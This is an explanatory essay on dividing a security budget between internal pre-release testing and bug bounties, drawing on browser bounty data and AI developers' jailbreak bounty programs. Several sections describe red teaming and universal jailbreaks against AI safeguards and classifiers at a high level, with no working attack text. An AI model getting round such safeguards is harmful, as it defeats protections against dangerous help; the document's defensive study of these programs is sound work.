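# Dividing an AI security budget between pre-release testing and bug bounties

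## What do internal testing and a bug bounty each buy?

Software companies look for security flaws in their own products in two main ways, and AI developers have adopted both. In internal pre-release testing, a company's staff and tools search the product before it goes out. A bug bounty is a standing offer to pay outsiders who privately report valid flaws to the company. Software companies have divided money between the two for about thirty years, while AI developers have done so for only a few.

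In the simplest case, a developer has a fixed budget and a release date, and must split the money between its own testers and bounty rewards. The split should depend on the marginal return, meaning the harm that the next dollar prevents, which can differ a lot from the average over all the dollars spent so far. A team that has found hundreds of flaws may still be the wrong place for the next dollar if it has already found most of what it can find. The release date matters because testing takes time as well as money, while a bounty usually starts to cost money once the product is out.

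### What the searchers are looking for

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker can use to do harm, for instance by reading other people's data or running code on a company's server. AI products have vulnerabilities too, but their developers also worry that a capable model will give dangerous help to anyone who asks, in biology or in breaking into computers. A safeguard is any measure meant to stop this. Anthropic's post *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes several layers of safeguards for the model Claude Fable 5. Anthropic trains the model to decline dangerous requests, runs safety classifiers alongside it, and checks past usage for patterns of misuse. The classifiers are smaller AI systems that screen requests and answers and block the dangerous ones.

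A jailbreak is an input or method that gets a model to give help its safeguards should block. Jailbreaks vary widely in how much they unlock. Anthropic sets its classifiers to block some probably harmless requests as a safety margin, and a minor jailbreak unlocks only requests in that margin. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks one dangerous behaviour. A universal jailbreak works across a wide range of forbidden requests, and AI developers have mostly offered money for this kind.

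To pay a bounty for a universal jailbreak, a developer has to define "a wide range" precisely enough to test. Anthropic's *Expanding our model safety bug bounty program*, from 2024, counted a jailbreak as universal if it got the model to answer a set number of specific harmful questions. OpenAI (2025) asked for a single prompt that would get ChatGPT agent, its model for carrying out tasks online, to answer all ten questions of a biology and chemistry challenge.

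Grading the lesser cases is harder. Software vendors have the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which rates a flaw from 0 to 10. AI developers had no agreed equivalent in mid-2026, when Anthropic published a draft scale for cybersecurity jailbreaks with five levels, from informational to critical. The score depends on how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how much effort it takes to use and how easily someone could obtain it. Without such a scale, it is hard to set bounty prices or defend a decision about a particular report.

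### Internal testing, step by step

For internal testing, the developer employs salaried testers and gives them full access to the system, including source code, design documents and unfinished versions. *Merchants of vulnerabilities* (Gal-Or, Hydari and Telang, 2026) includes automated scanning as engineers add code, code review, and penetration testing, where a tester tries to break in. It also mentions fuzzing, which is feeding a program large amounts of odd input until something fails. When a tester finds a flaw, the engineers responsible fix it and the tester tries again, so customers never run the faulty version.

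For AI models, much of this work is red teaming, which means testing a system by attacking it as an adversary would. The results depend heavily on which version is tested. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) compares the options. An early snapshot without safeguards reveals what the model can do unrestricted, but the findings may be obsolete by launch. A nearly finished version lets testers attack the safeguards themselves. Even that version may lack the live product's policy enforcement and misuse detection, and so differ slightly from what users will get. Testing after release removes this difference, but testers then find problems only once users already have access.

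Testing also has diminishing returns. Gal-Or and colleagues model the probability that a severe flaw survives to release as falling with testing time, but by less each week. They assume that practically all complex software ships with some flaws, since testers can't reproduce everything that users and attackers will try. Another month of testing costs a month of salaries plus whatever the delay costs in sales and market position, and in a fast-moving market the cost of delay could easily be larger.

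A developer can partly get around this by adding people instead of weeks. In the month before it launched Fable 5 in June 2026, Anthropic moved staff from other teams and doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on the model's cybersecurity safeguards. This took those staff away from other work, a loss that may not show up in a testing budget.

### A bounty, step by step

*Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (Wang, Banchio and colleagues, 2025) gives an inside account of Google's bounty program, one of the largest. Google first publishes what is in scope and the maximum it will pay, which depends on how sensitive the affected product is and what the flaw would let an attacker do. In July 2024, the top figure rose from $31,337 to $101,010. Reviewers can add bonuses or apply penalties, for example for the quality of the report.

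A researcher who finds a possible security bug files a report, and triage begins, which means checking, grading and de-duplicating reports. A security engineer at Google decides whether the report describes a security bug, tries to reproduce it and assesses the damage it could do. When the queue is long, this can take a couple of weeks. If the report is valid, the engineer files a bug with the product team and a panel votes on the reward, which usually takes another two to three weeks. The product team fixes the bug and a security engineer verifies the fix.

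Most reports never lead to a product bug. The product may be working as intended, the impact may be too small to act on, or another outsider or Google's own staff may have found the flaw first. The bounty doesn't have to pay for flaws that staff find first, so spending on internal testing can reduce spending on bounties.

A bug bounty pays only the first person to report each valid flaw. If ten people each spend a month hunting for the same flaw, nine of them earn nothing, so the hunters carry the risk of a fruitless search. Many people accept these terms. Google paid 632 researchers from 68 countries in 2023.

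The reward also buys some secrecy. Bounty rules generally require coordinated disclosure, under which the finder reports the flaw privately and publishes only after the developer has had time to fix it. Gal-Or and colleagues count this secrecy as a benefit to the developer separate from learning about the flaw, but they note a downside for users, who may keep using a product they don't know is unsafe.

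How long that lasts depends on the repair. Atefi, Sivagnanam and colleagues (2023), in *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs*, measured the time from first report to patch in two browser projects. In Chromium, the code base behind Google Chrome, it averaged 81 days for flaws in stable releases, which ordinary people use, and 12 days for flaws that affected only development versions. Firefox had the opposite pattern, with 74 days for stable releases and 103 for development versions, so flaws found early are not always fixed faster. The dependable advantage of finding a flaw early is that few people are running the software while it waits for a patch.

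Fixing a jailbreak may also have an ongoing downside. When Anthropic trained a better classifier to block one reported bypass of Fable 5, the new classifier flagged harmless coding requests more often.

### Paying for effort and paying for results

A developer pays internal testers a salary for their effort, however many flaws they find, so it knows the cost in advance. Bounties reward results, so spending on them rises with the number of flaws that outsiders find. Gal-Or and colleagues draw this contrast. It holds for the rewards but not for the whole bounty program, because someone still has to read the reports that earn nothing.

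A little algebra makes the difference clearer. Let $F$ be the fixed cost of having a program at all: writing rules, legal work, a platform's fees, people to answer researchers. Let $c$ be the cost of checking one report, $R$ the number of reports, $V$ the number of valid new flaws among them and $p$ the average reward. The program costs

$$F + cR + pV,$$

and each valid flaw therefore costs

$$p + c\,\frac{R}{V} + \frac{F}{V}.$$

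Only the first term appears in the published price list. Suppose, with invented numbers, that twenty reports arrive for every valid one and that each takes $150 of an engineer's time to check. Checking then adds $3,000 to the cost of every flaw, on top of the reward. The last term is largest for small programs, which spread the fixed cost over few finds. This is one reason smaller vendors tend to use platforms such as HackerOne and Bugcrowd, which connect researchers with vendors and handle much of the intake, triage and payment.

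*Bug Bounty Programs in the AI Era* (Oyama, Kamba and Ota, 2026) documents that the middle term has become a serious problem. AI tools have made it easy to produce plausible reports of flaws that don't exist. Bugcrowd said its queue grew 334 percent over three weeks, and the maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, ended their bounty in January 2026 after a flood of AI-generated reports. Platforms and vendors have responded by making it harder to take part. Immunefi limits newcomers to one report a day until they have earned a reward, Cantina asks for a deposit that it keeps if the report is spam, and GitHub requires a working demonstration of each bug.

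These rules reduce worthless reports, but they also burden capable researchers without hindering attackers, who never use the platform. In one case that Oyama and colleagues cite, the security company GitGuardian reported leaked private keys and got nothing, because the people doing triage wanted proof that would have required an actual attack.

A bounty is also hard to fit into a fixed budget because the developer can't know beforehand how many valid flaws people will find, and a worse product will cost more. Developers can limit this cost. In 2025, OpenAI offered its $25,000 reward only to the first person to produce a universal jailbreak, so a second success would not have doubled the cost. Developers can also reduce the number of reports by running a private program, open only to invited or approved researchers. Anthropic (2025) said it made a bounty invitation-only so that it could respond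 to submissions promptly.

A lack of findings is also harder to interpret from a bug bounty than from internal testing. If staff spend a month attacking one component and find nothing, the developer at least knows that someone competent looked. If a bounty brings in no reports about it, the component may be secure, or the reward may have been too low for anyone to try.

### From Netscape to the AI programs

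Atefi and colleagues name Netscape, the company behind an early web browser, as the forerunner of bug bounties. In October 1995 it offered rewards for bugs in the test versions of Navigator 2.0. According to *Bugs Bounty* (1995), a sarcastic mailing-list post signed "Alice de 'nonymous", Netscape promised $1,000 to the first person to report a severe security bug that the company could reproduce, Netscape merchandise for lesser security bugs, and a chance at a mug or polo shirt for other severe bugs. A spokeswoman told the Associated Press, in *Bag A Bad Bug For Bucks*, that Netscape wanted the product to be "as solid as possible" at release. In August 2004 the Mozilla Foundation, which grew out of Netscape's browser, began paying $500 for each critical security bug (Mozilla, 2004). The software company Linspire and the entrepreneur Mark Shuttleworth provided seed money. Microsoft started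 paying outsiders directly in 2013.

Anthropic already ran a private program on its released models when it added a bounty for universal jailbreaks in 2024. OpenAI's biology challenge followed in July 2025. In March 2026, OpenAI opened a public bounty for misuse and safety problems, separate from its bounty for ordinary security flaws (OpenAI, 2026).

### Who searches, and when

Who searches for vulnerabilities and when they search are separate choices. Staff and outsiders each search both before and after release, though people often speak as if staff search only before it and outsiders only after.

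Companies normally have staff look for vulnerabilities before release. Even as it launched its bounties, Microsoft wrote in *Filling A Gap In the Vulnerability Market* that "you can't pen-test or bounty your way to security" and that its deepest security investments were still in the pre-release stages.

Outsiders can also look for flaws before release. Netscape's contest closed when the final version shipped, and one of Microsoft's first bounties covered a preview of Internet Explorer 11. In May 2025 Anthropic invited researchers to attack classifiers it had not yet deployed publicly.

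Company staff also look for problems after release, which is easy to overlook. One of Google's reasons for closing an outsider's report is that its own staff had already found the problem, which for a live product means they were still looking.

The fourth combination, outsiders testing after release, is what most people mean by a bug bounty. In July 2026, OpenAI (2026) turned its biology bounty into a continuing private program. The program covers GPT-5.6 and later models, and everyone accepted must sign a non-disclosure agreement.

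The boundaries are loose. When its May 2025 program closed, Anthropic moved the participants straight to a new one on the just-released Claude Opus 4. The form of payment can also vary separately from who does the testing. A contracted penetration-testing firm is made up of outsiders, but the developer pays for their effort.

Who searches for flaws and when they search usually go together in practice, so the effects of the two choices are easy to confuse. In the Chromium data of Atefi and colleagues, 1,297 outsiders reported flaws in stable releases and only 198 reported flaws in development versions. If staff and outsiders find different things, some of the difference may come from the version each group examined rather than from who they are. The advantages of each route also depend on separate choices. Searching early lets a developer fix flaws before users run into them, and the developer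 can get this benefit by paying outsiders to search early. Bringing in more and different people widens the range of expertise, whenever they search.

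## Do outside hunters find flaws that in-house teams miss?

The best way to split the budget depends largely on how much the flaws found by outsiders overlap with those found by staff. A bounty mostly pays for reports that staff would have produced anyway if both groups find the same flaws, but if they find different ones, cutting either budget leaves flaws in the product that the other group is unlikely to find.

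A new find isn't automatically worth much, though. Atefi and colleagues point out that a report has little value if staff would have found the flaw before any attacker did, or if no attacker would ever have found it. What matters is the chance that an attacker would have been next. As a rough model, suppose attackers find a given flaw at a constant rate $a$ and staff find it at a rate $s$. Attackers then get there first with probability

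$$\frac{a}{a+s}.$$

If staff would take two years on average to find a flaw and attackers would take eight, attackers would find it first one time in five. So it matters how soon staff would have found a flaw, as well as whether they would have found it eventually.

### Who reported what in two browsers

Atefi and colleagues compared outside hunters with in-house teams using the public bug trackers of Chromium and Firefox. They collected 25,358 valid security reports for Chromium from 2008 to 2022 and 6,066 for Firefox from 2012 to 2022. Outsiders made 12,221 of the Chromium reports (48 percent) and 1,837 of the Firefox reports (30 percent).

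To separate outside finders from internal ones in Chromium, the researchers at first counted anyone with a Google or Chromium email address as internal, but this misclassified some people. One apparent member of Chrome's security team used a Gmail address, and a former member reported flaws for rewards from a Chromium address after leaving Google. Google staff had also copied privately submitted reports into the tracker, so the researchers searched the comments for thanks and reward notices that named the real finder. Firefox tags outside reports and bounties, but about 650 reports that looked internal turned out to come from outsiders. The researchers identified the finder for 98 percent of external Chromium reports and could distinguish internal from external reports for 97 percent of Firefox reports.

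The two groups' reports differed significantly in flaw type, component, severity, programming language and release channel (stable or development). In Chromium, the most common type in internal reports was the memory buffer error, where a program reads or writes outside its allotted memory, at 32.5 percent. Outsiders most often reported expired pointers, where a program keeps using memory it has already released. In Firefox, memory buffer errors were the most common type in both groups, but outsiders most often found flaws in the code that handles the structure of web pages, while internal reports most often concerned the part of the JavaScript engine that compiles code as it runs. External reports were also more common than internal ones among critical flaws.

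Statistical significance means less here than it might seem. The researchers used Pearson's chi-squared test, which checks whether two distributions differ at all, so with thousands of reports it detects small differences as well as large ones. The test also treats every report as independent, although a person or tool that finds a flaw-prone part of the code may file several similar reports. The two groups also had a lot in common. Blink, the part of Chromium that draws web pages, was the most common component for both.

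A more serious complication is that 78.9 percent of external reports in Chromium affected stable releases, compared with 50.1 percent of internal ones. When Atefi and colleagues compared only reports that affected stable releases, the groups still differed significantly in flaw type, component, severity and language in both browsers. However, the most visible contrast in Chromium disappeared, because memory buffer errors were the most common type for both groups. The choice of version seems to explain only part of the difference between staff and outsiders.

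### How often two people find the same flaw

Researchers can also study overlap by counting rediscoveries, where someone independently finds a flaw that someone else has already reported. If a flaw is easy to find, several people should find it before the vendor patches it. The rediscovery rate is the share of flaws that at least two people report independently, so a flaw that five people report counts the same as one that two report.

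People first debated how often separate finders discover the same flaw because they wanted to know whether looking for flaws was worthwhile. In *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea*, Eric Rescorla argued that it does little good if attackers are unlikely to find the same flaws, since a patch also tells attackers where the flaw was. Ozment responded in *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting* (2005) with data from Microsoft's security bulletins for 2002 to 2004. Microsoft credited an outside finder for 182 flaws, and 14 of these had two or three independent finders. Ozment checked this by reading the finders' own reports or writing to them.

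*Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) found a higher rate, 12.7 percent, among 2,679 mostly high-severity and critical flaws. The researchers had to lower their first estimates for Chrome and Firefox by about three percentage points. Many of the apparent Chrome duplicates were repeat reports from the same person or from ClusterFuzz, Google's automated fuzzing system.

| Source | Software | Share of flaws rediscovered |
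|---|---|---|
| Ozment | Microsoft products, 2002–2004 | 7.7% |
| Herr and colleagues | Chrome, stable releases | 10.8% |
| Herr and colleagues | Firefox, extended-support releases | 14.0% |
| Herr and colleagues | Android | 21.9% |
| Herr and colleagues | OpenSSL | 3.5% |
| Atefi and colleagues | Chromium, stable releases | 8.6% |
| Atefi and colleagues | Chromium, development releases | 4.3% |
| Atefi and colleagues | Firefox, stable releases | 9.3% |
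| Atefi and colleagues | Firefox, development releases | 12.4% |

The low figure for OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, is based on only 57 flaws and on poor records. Two groups independently found its best-known flaw, Heartbleed, within days of each other in 2014, but OpenSSL's list credits only one of them.

Atefi and colleagues conclude that flaws in stable releases of both Chromium and Firefox are harder to find than flaws in development releases, once you account for how many people were looking and for how long. In Chromium, the rediscovery rate was about twice as high for stable releases, but exposure was roughly 43 times as high, because about 6.5 times as many outsiders reported stable flaws and those flaws stayed unpatched about 6.5 times as long. In Firefox, the stable rate was a quarter lower with about equal exposure, because more outsiders reported stable flaws (413,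 compared with 285 for development flaws) but those flaws were patched sooner.

This multiplication is crude because the number of people who reported something isn't the number who searched, and because staff and automated tools rediscover flaws too. But Atefi and colleagues also compared flaws week by week, counting only those still unpatched, and again found lower rediscovery rates in stable releases, as you'd expect if testing during development removes many of the flaws that are easy to find.

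Most rediscoveries come soon after the first report. In both browsers, the chance of a rediscovery fell steeply over the first few days, and the remaining flaws turned up slowly after that. Herr and colleagues found that only 10 of 195 rediscovered Chrome flaws took more than six months. Atefi and colleagues infer that the pool of easy flaws is limited and that other flaws may stay hidden for a long time. They considered whether hunters were holding back flaws in development releases to earn more once a stable release came out, but found no evidence in the reward rules that flaws in stable releases paid more.

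Ozment suggests several other reasons people would find the same flaws. They may use similar tools, or someone may publicise a new kind of flaw and prompt others to look for it. Sometimes a class of software becomes a target, as when researchers published 22 flaws in graphics libraries between August and October 2004.

Rediscovery rates also partly reflect how many people are looking for a type of flaw, so a high rate doesn't necessarily mean that a flaw is easy to find. Atefi and colleagues found that people rediscovered critical flaws more often than most others, which they partly attribute to the higher rewards. Figures that Bugcrowd gave Herr and colleagues showed the opposite pattern, with a rediscovery rate of 16.9 percent for its most severe tier and 28.1 percent for the next.

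### Why a low rate doesn't settle the matter

I don't think a rediscovery rate of around 10 percent shows that staff would have missed the other 90 percent.

The published rates combine all pairs of finders, including pairs of outsiders, so they don't measure how often outsiders and staff find the same flaws. If the pool of flaws is large, even two people with identical skills will rarely find the same one. In that case, more searching by anyone, including staff, would turn up new flaws.

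The count also stops when the vendor releases a patch, because hardly anyone reports a flaw that is already public. The Chromium rate of 8.6 percent for stable releases covers an average of 81 days. If rediscovery continued at that pace, people would find about a third of the flaws again within a year. This estimate is probably too high, since rediscovery slows after the first few days, but it gives an idea of how many rediscoveries a short window can miss.

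Poor records also hide some of the overlap between what staff and outsiders find. People at Cisco, Apple and OpenSSL told Herr and colleagues that internal teams may fix flaws without recording them. When an outsider later reports a flaw that staff already know about, many organisations don't log a duplicate. In one Chrome case from 2012, two outsiders reported the same flaw a week apart, and a member of Google's security team then noted that Google had found it too. Herr and colleagues counted this as a rediscovery only because of the second outsider's report, so without it their data would have missed the overlap between Google's staff and the first outsider.

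### What attackers used

A bounty does the most good when hunters find the flaws that attackers would otherwise use. To check whether they do, Atefi and colleagues searched a US government catalogue and comments in the bug trackers for flaws that attackers had exploited. They found 37 in Chromium and 18 in Firefox.

All 37 exploited Chromium flaws affected stable releases, compared with 78.9 percent of external reports. The exploited flaws were also more serious. In Chromium, 71.4 percent were high severity, compared with 45.3 percent of external reports. In Firefox, 62.5 percent were critical, compared with 25.8 percent of external reports. Memory buffer errors were the most common exploited type in both browsers, and outsiders reported many of these. The clearest mismatch was in Firefox's XPConnect component, which had the most exploited flaws but relatively few external reports.

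Atefi and colleagues suggest that vendors use rewards to steer hunters towards the kinds of flaws that attackers exploit. This seems reasonable, but the evidence is thin, and they acknowledge that the results may not generalise. In Firefox, 16 of the 18 exploited flaws affected stable releases, but with so few cases, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from two-thirds to nearly all. The researchers couldn't test whether exploited flaws differed from external reports in type or component, because too many categories were empty.

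Comparing reported flaws with exploited ones has another problem, which more cases wouldn't fix. When a hunter reports a flaw and users install the patch, attackers lose the chance to exploit it, so flaws caught through the bounty tend to be missing from the exploited group. Even a bounty aimed at exactly the right flaws could therefore leave a gap between what hunters report and what attackers use. Attackers' preference for stable releases is also unsurprising, since most people run those.

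Flaws that skilled attackers keep for themselves may be especially hard to rediscover. In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017), Ablon and Bogart of the RAND Corporation studied a private collection of 207 flaws and estimated that outsiders publicly rediscovered only 5.8 percent within a year, and under 1 percent within 90 days. Herr and colleagues think these rates are too low, partly because only about 127 of the flaws had accurate dates. But they also note that RAND's collection was meant to resemble what a sophisticated state might hold, whereas their own data came from flaws reported to vendors. If RAND's figures are roughly right for such collections, ordinary bounty hunting removes few of the flaws that the most capable attackers rely on.

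### Why a second team might help

There is a theoretical case for having differently skilled people test the same product. Brady, Anderson and Ball, in *Murphy’s law, the fitness of evolving species* (1999), modelled the testing of a large program. If a fraction $E_i$ of possible tests would trigger a particular bug, the bug survives $t$ random tests with probability

$$p_i = e^{-E_i t}.$$

For a single bug this falls quickly. A large program has many bugs, though, and some are much easier to trigger than others. Testers remove the easy ones first and are left with the hard ones. Brady and colleagues show that, over a wide range of $t$, the chance that the next test fails is then about

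$$E \approx \frac{k}{t},$$

where $k$ depends on the program's initial quality and on how much of it the tests cover. Doubling the amount of testing only halves the failure rate.

In practice, testers concentrate on the areas they know, and bugs elsewhere survive no matter how long they test. Suppose one tester has run 10,000 tests on one part of a program, and another has run 1,000 on a separate part of the same size and initial quality. On this model, the second tester is finding bugs ten times as fast. Brady and colleagues say this matches their experience of software development, where a new tester often quickly finds important bugs in a program that someone else has already tested. They recommend that testers work in parallel rather than one after another.

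The model is about reliability, but many security flaws, as Ozment notes, appear only when someone deliberately enters abnormal input, so tests that resemble ordinary use may not reveal them. The model also doesn't require the second tester to be an outsider. Brady and colleagues were mainly discussing test stages run by different people at software companies, and a company could get some of the same benefit by rotating staff between products. A bounty with hundreds of hunters probably brings in a wider range of skills than a company could hire, but the model can't establish this because it depends on who takes part.

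Interviews offer some support for the idea that outside hunters find flaws that in-house teams miss. In *Hackers vs. Testers* (2018), Votipka, Stevens and colleagues asked 25 internal testers and outside hunters how they find flaws, how they develop their skills and what difficulties they face. According to Atefi and colleagues, the study reported key differences between the two groups. A study of this size can suggest why the groups might find different flaws, but a vendor can't use it to estimate how many extra flaws a bounty would bring in.

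### Would staff have found them anyway?

The browser data make it fairly likely that outsiders find some flaws that internal teams miss. The data are much weaker evidence that staff couldn't have found those flaws with more time or money, because the two groups differed in more than skill.

Atefi and colleagues count Chromium reports from ClusterFuzz, an automated fuzzing system, as internal, along with those from Google's staff. Some of the contrast between internal and outside reports may therefore be between a fuzzer and people. Separating ClusterFuzz's reports from the staff's would help show how much.

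Pay is another possible explanation. Rewards for Chromium and Firefox bugs mostly depend on severity, which gives hunters a reason to look for critical flaws and ignore minor ones. Salaried staff don't have this incentive, and might report a different mix of flaws if they did.

Access to source code could matter too, although less for Chromium and Firefox than for most products. Anyone can read their code, so outsiders could examine much of what staff could. With closed software, outsiders might find fewer flaws, or flaws less like those staff find. Herr and colleagues asked more than a dozen vendors and open-source projects for data but couldn't get disclosure records from Apple, Microsoft or Cisco, so there is little data to check this against.

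A direct test would have staff and outsiders examine the same version of a product for the same length of time and for similar pay, with no fixes made until both had finished. Comparing the flaws each group found would show how much they overlap. None of these studies did this. Leaving known flaws open in a live product would be risky, so it would be better to run the test on an unreleased version.

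A vendor can get a rough answer more cheaply by logging every flaw its staff find and checking each valid outside report against the log. If half of the reported flaws were already in the log, the bounty would be adding much less than its number of valid reports suggests. The check would still somewhat overstate what outsiders added, because it would credit them with flaws that staff were about to find.

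## What does a flaw cost by each route?

Even if outsiders find flaws that staff would have missed, a vendor needs to know what those flaws cost and whether more testers could find as many for the same money. Vendors publish what they pay in bounties but very little about what they spend for their own staff to find a flaw, so researchers have mostly compared the cost of a whole bounty program with an engineer's salary.

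### Bounties and salaries

*An Empirical Study of Vulnerability Rewards Programs* (Finifter, Akhawe and Wagner, 2013) examined about three years of the Chrome and Firefox bounties. Google spent about $580,000 on 501 Chrome bounties, or roughly $1,160 each. Mozilla spent about $570,000 on 190 Firefox bounties, or $3,000 each. Bounty hunters found 28 percent of the patched flaws in Chrome's security advisories over this period and 24 percent of those in Firefox's.

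Mozilla paid a flat $3,000 per flaw, while Google mostly paid $500 or $1,000, and up to $10,000 for more serious flaws. Google got more than twice as many flaws for about the same money, but its pricing wasn't necessarily better, because Mozilla may have been buying more serious flaws. Firefox had far more critical flaws, which Finifter and colleagues attribute to its architecture.

SecurityWeek's *Bug Bounty Programs More Cost-Effective Than Hiring Security Experts* reports that the researchers put the cost of the bounties at $485 a day for Chrome and $658 for Firefox. They estimated that a developer on a browser security team cost around $500 a day, assuming a $100,000 salary and 50 percent overhead, and concluded that either program cost about as much as one team member. This slightly understates the relative cost of the bounties, because over a full year the programs cost about $177,000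 and $240,000, while the developer cost $150,000.

Google paid 371 bounties for flaws in stable releases of Chrome, and its most prolific internal researcher found 263 flaws. The bounties cost about $400,000 over three years, or $1,080 each. If the researcher found those 263 flaws over the same three years and did no other work, each cost about $1,710, so a bounty was about 37 percent cheaper. SecurityWeek reports a much larger advantage from the study, with bounties two to hundreds of times as cost-effective as hiring experts. The result depends heavily on the employee chosen, because most would find far fewer flaws, which raises the cost of each, but would also spend some of their paid time on other work, which lowers it.

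Walshe and Simpson's *An Empirical Study of Bug Bounty Programs* makes a similar comparison for HackerOne programs, using data from December 2018 and January 2019. The average program cost $230 a day, or about $84,000 a year, and brought in 156 valid reports, about 13 of them critical. The study puts the first-year cost of a software engineer at $65,133, so the average program cost more than one engineer but less than two.

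Both figures in this comparison are uncertain. The engineer's cost includes only an average London salary and recruitment, and security specialists probably earn more. The 95 percent confidence interval for the average program's cost runs from $126 to $334 a day, or from less than the cost of one engineer to almost the cost of two. A few programs also cost far more than the rest. Oath, an internet company, spent almost $1 million a year on its program.

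Dividing the yearly cost by the number of reports gives about $540 per valid report, but this average is a poor guide to the price of a serious flaw. Among 3,000 recently disclosed reports, Walshe and Simpson found average rewards of $7,924 for critical flaws, $2,610 for high-severity ones, $786 for medium and $225 for low. With the mix of severities in that sample, the average report would cost about $1,500, nearly three times $540, so the disclosed reports probably aren't typical.

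### Costs missing from the comparison

Walshe and Simpson acknowledge that comparing costs is of limited use without knowing how productive the engineers are. The comparisons also omit much of the work needed to turn a suspected flaw into a repaired one. Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro (2026), in *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?*, give a fuller formula for the cost of each accepted flaw:

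$$C_{accepted} = \frac{C_G + C_V + C_R + C_T}{N_c\,\pi_s}$$

Here $C_G$ is the cost of generating candidate reports, $C_V$ of checking them, $C_R$ of preparing fixes and $C_T$ of prioritising, reviewing and shipping those fixes. $N_c$ is the number of candidates and $\pi_s$ is the share that are genuine. Pesoli and colleagues wrote the formula for searches that use AI models, but it also applies to searches by people. When staff search, the vendor pays for every stage. In a bounty, hunters cover the search and some of the checking, and the vendor pays for the rest, plus the reward.

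Checking bounty reports can be a lot of work. Google (2025) reported that its Cloud bounty, launched in October 2024, had triaged over 400 reports, found over 200 separate flaws, and paid over $500,000 in rewards. In 2025 the same program processed 1,774 reports and rewarded 143 researchers, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Paid Out $17 Million in Bug Bounty Rewards in 2025*. Google publishes the rewards but not the cost of its engineers' time.

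A flaw costs money to repair, whoever finds it. If checking, fixing and shipping cost a hypothetical $3,000 per flaw by either route, the Chrome comparison becomes about $4,080 for the bounty and $4,710 for the internal researcher, and the bounty's advantage shrinks from 37 percent to 13 percent.

The search is cheap for the vendor partly because hunters do so much of it unpaid. Finifter and colleagues found that most people who received a reward received only one, and that hunting rarely paid as well as a full-time job. Google's *VRP 2025 Year in Review* reports over $17 million in rewards to over 700 researchers, an average of about $24,000. But this average leaves out everyone who searched and earned nothing, and a few top hunters probably raise it. A vendor can count the unpaid hours as a saving as long as people are still willing to work on those terms.

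A salary also pays for work other than finding flaws, such as designing safer code, fixing the flaws outsiders report and deciding which reports are valid. For example, Google added a protection called MiraclePtr to Chrome. It makes many expired-pointer flaws much harder to exploit, and Google no longer treats flaws behind it as exploitable security bugs. Measuring staff by the number of flaws they find would give them no credit for this work, and would even count against them because fewer flaws are left to find.

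### Why the average price rose

The average Chrome reward has risen almost ninefold since the first three years, according to Google (2024) and its later report. Firefox's average was slightly lower in 2017–2019 than at first, according to SecurityWeek. These figures are not adjusted for inflation.

| Program | Period | Total rewards | Flaws | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome | 2010–2013 | $580,000 | 501 | $1,160 |
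| Chrome | 2023 | $2.1 million | 359 | $5,850 |
| Chrome | 2024 | $3.4 million | 337 | $10,100 |
| Firefox | 2010–2013 | $570,000 | 190 | $3,000 |
| Firefox | 2017–2019 | nearly $1 million | about 350 | $2,700 |

Google was paying more, but for a different mix of flaws. MiraclePtr probably removed some of the easier reports from the count, and in 2024 Google raised its top Chrome reward to $250,000 to encourage deeper research. The mix also changed on Android, where submissions fell by 8 percent in 2024 but the number of critical and high-severity flaws rose by 2 percent. Google says researchers named Android's improved security as their main difficulty. A rising price per flaw can therefore mean the vendor's own security work is succeeding.

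### What happened when Google paid more

A vendor needs to know how many more flaws a higher reward would bring in, and average prices don't show this. Wang and colleagues studied the question using Google's July 2024 reward increase, which more than tripled the top reward in its main program. Rewards rose most for the most sensitive products and did not rise for some lower-priority ones.

The researchers collected 957 bugs that 487 people had reported between January 2023 and December 2024. They counted only confirmed vulnerabilities, removed duplicates and left out bugs from grants and live events. They compared these with 367 bugs from two other Google programs, covering abuse and open-source software, where the posted rewards had stayed much the same.

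They first compared the average number of bugs per month before and after the increase. They then fitted a trend line to each period to see whether the number jumped in July or started growing faster. They also ran a Chow test, which checks whether two separate lines fit the data better than one.

Elasticity measures how strongly hunters responded to changes in reward. It is the percentage change in bugs divided by the percentage change in the average reward Google actually paid. An elasticity of 0.2 means that doubling the average reward would bring in about 20 percent more bugs.

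| Type of bug | Bugs per month, before and after | Average reward, before and after | Elasticity (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 35.4 → 48.3 | $1,507 → $4,175 | 0.21 (0.09–0.45) |
| High severity or above | 9.88 → 15.33 | $2,292 → $7,558 | about 0.25 (0.08–0.65) |
| High merit | 1.5 → 5.7 | $5,064 → $11,567 | 2.16 (0.70–9.00) |
| Tier 0 | 0.33 → 3.33 | $7,417 → $16,626 | 7.24 (2.20–32.44) |

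Tier 0 covers the products where a flaw would have the widest impact, and Google's reviewers label exceptional reports "high merit". A bug can belong to more than one of these groups.

The evidence is strongest for Tier 0, where the rise was significant in every test, but the elasticity estimate is very imprecise because it is based on about 6 bugs in the 18 months before the increase and 20 in the six months after. The number of bugs of high severity or above rose by about half, which was significant in the comparison of monthly averages but not in the trend-line tests or the Chow test.

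The low elasticity for bugs overall fits earlier work. Oyama and colleagues cite Sridhar and Ng, who analyzed over 3,800 program-months on HackerOne, also found a low response to rewards, and concluded that money wasn't most researchers' main motive. Walshe and Simpson found almost no relationship between a program's average bounty and its number of reports. Their comparison is weaker evidence because the programs covered different products, and a company whose product is hard to break may have to pay more and still get fewer reports.

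### Who responded

Wang and colleagues separated the bugs found by veterans, who had taken part before the increase, from those found by newcomers. Veterans found fewer bugs overall after July 2024, which is hard to interpret because some hunters always stop taking part. But they found more Tier 0 and high-merit bugs, so the higher rewards seem to have redirected their effort toward those bugs.

The higher rewards seem to have attracted a small group of very productive people, though the number of newcomers each month didn't rise much. Most newcomers never find a valid bug, so a vendor that raises its rewards may do better to judge the result by who joins and what they find than by the number of new accounts.

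### How far the reward explains the rise

Wang and colleagues had only six months of data after the increase, and serious bugs can take months to find, so they may have missed some of the effect. Other changes could have made the effect look larger. In October 2024 Google relaunched its Cloud bounty as a separate program, with its own publicity. When the researchers excluded Cloud bugs, which made up about 40 percent of the main program before the split, the overall rise in bugs disappeared, but Tier 0 and high-merit bugs still increased.

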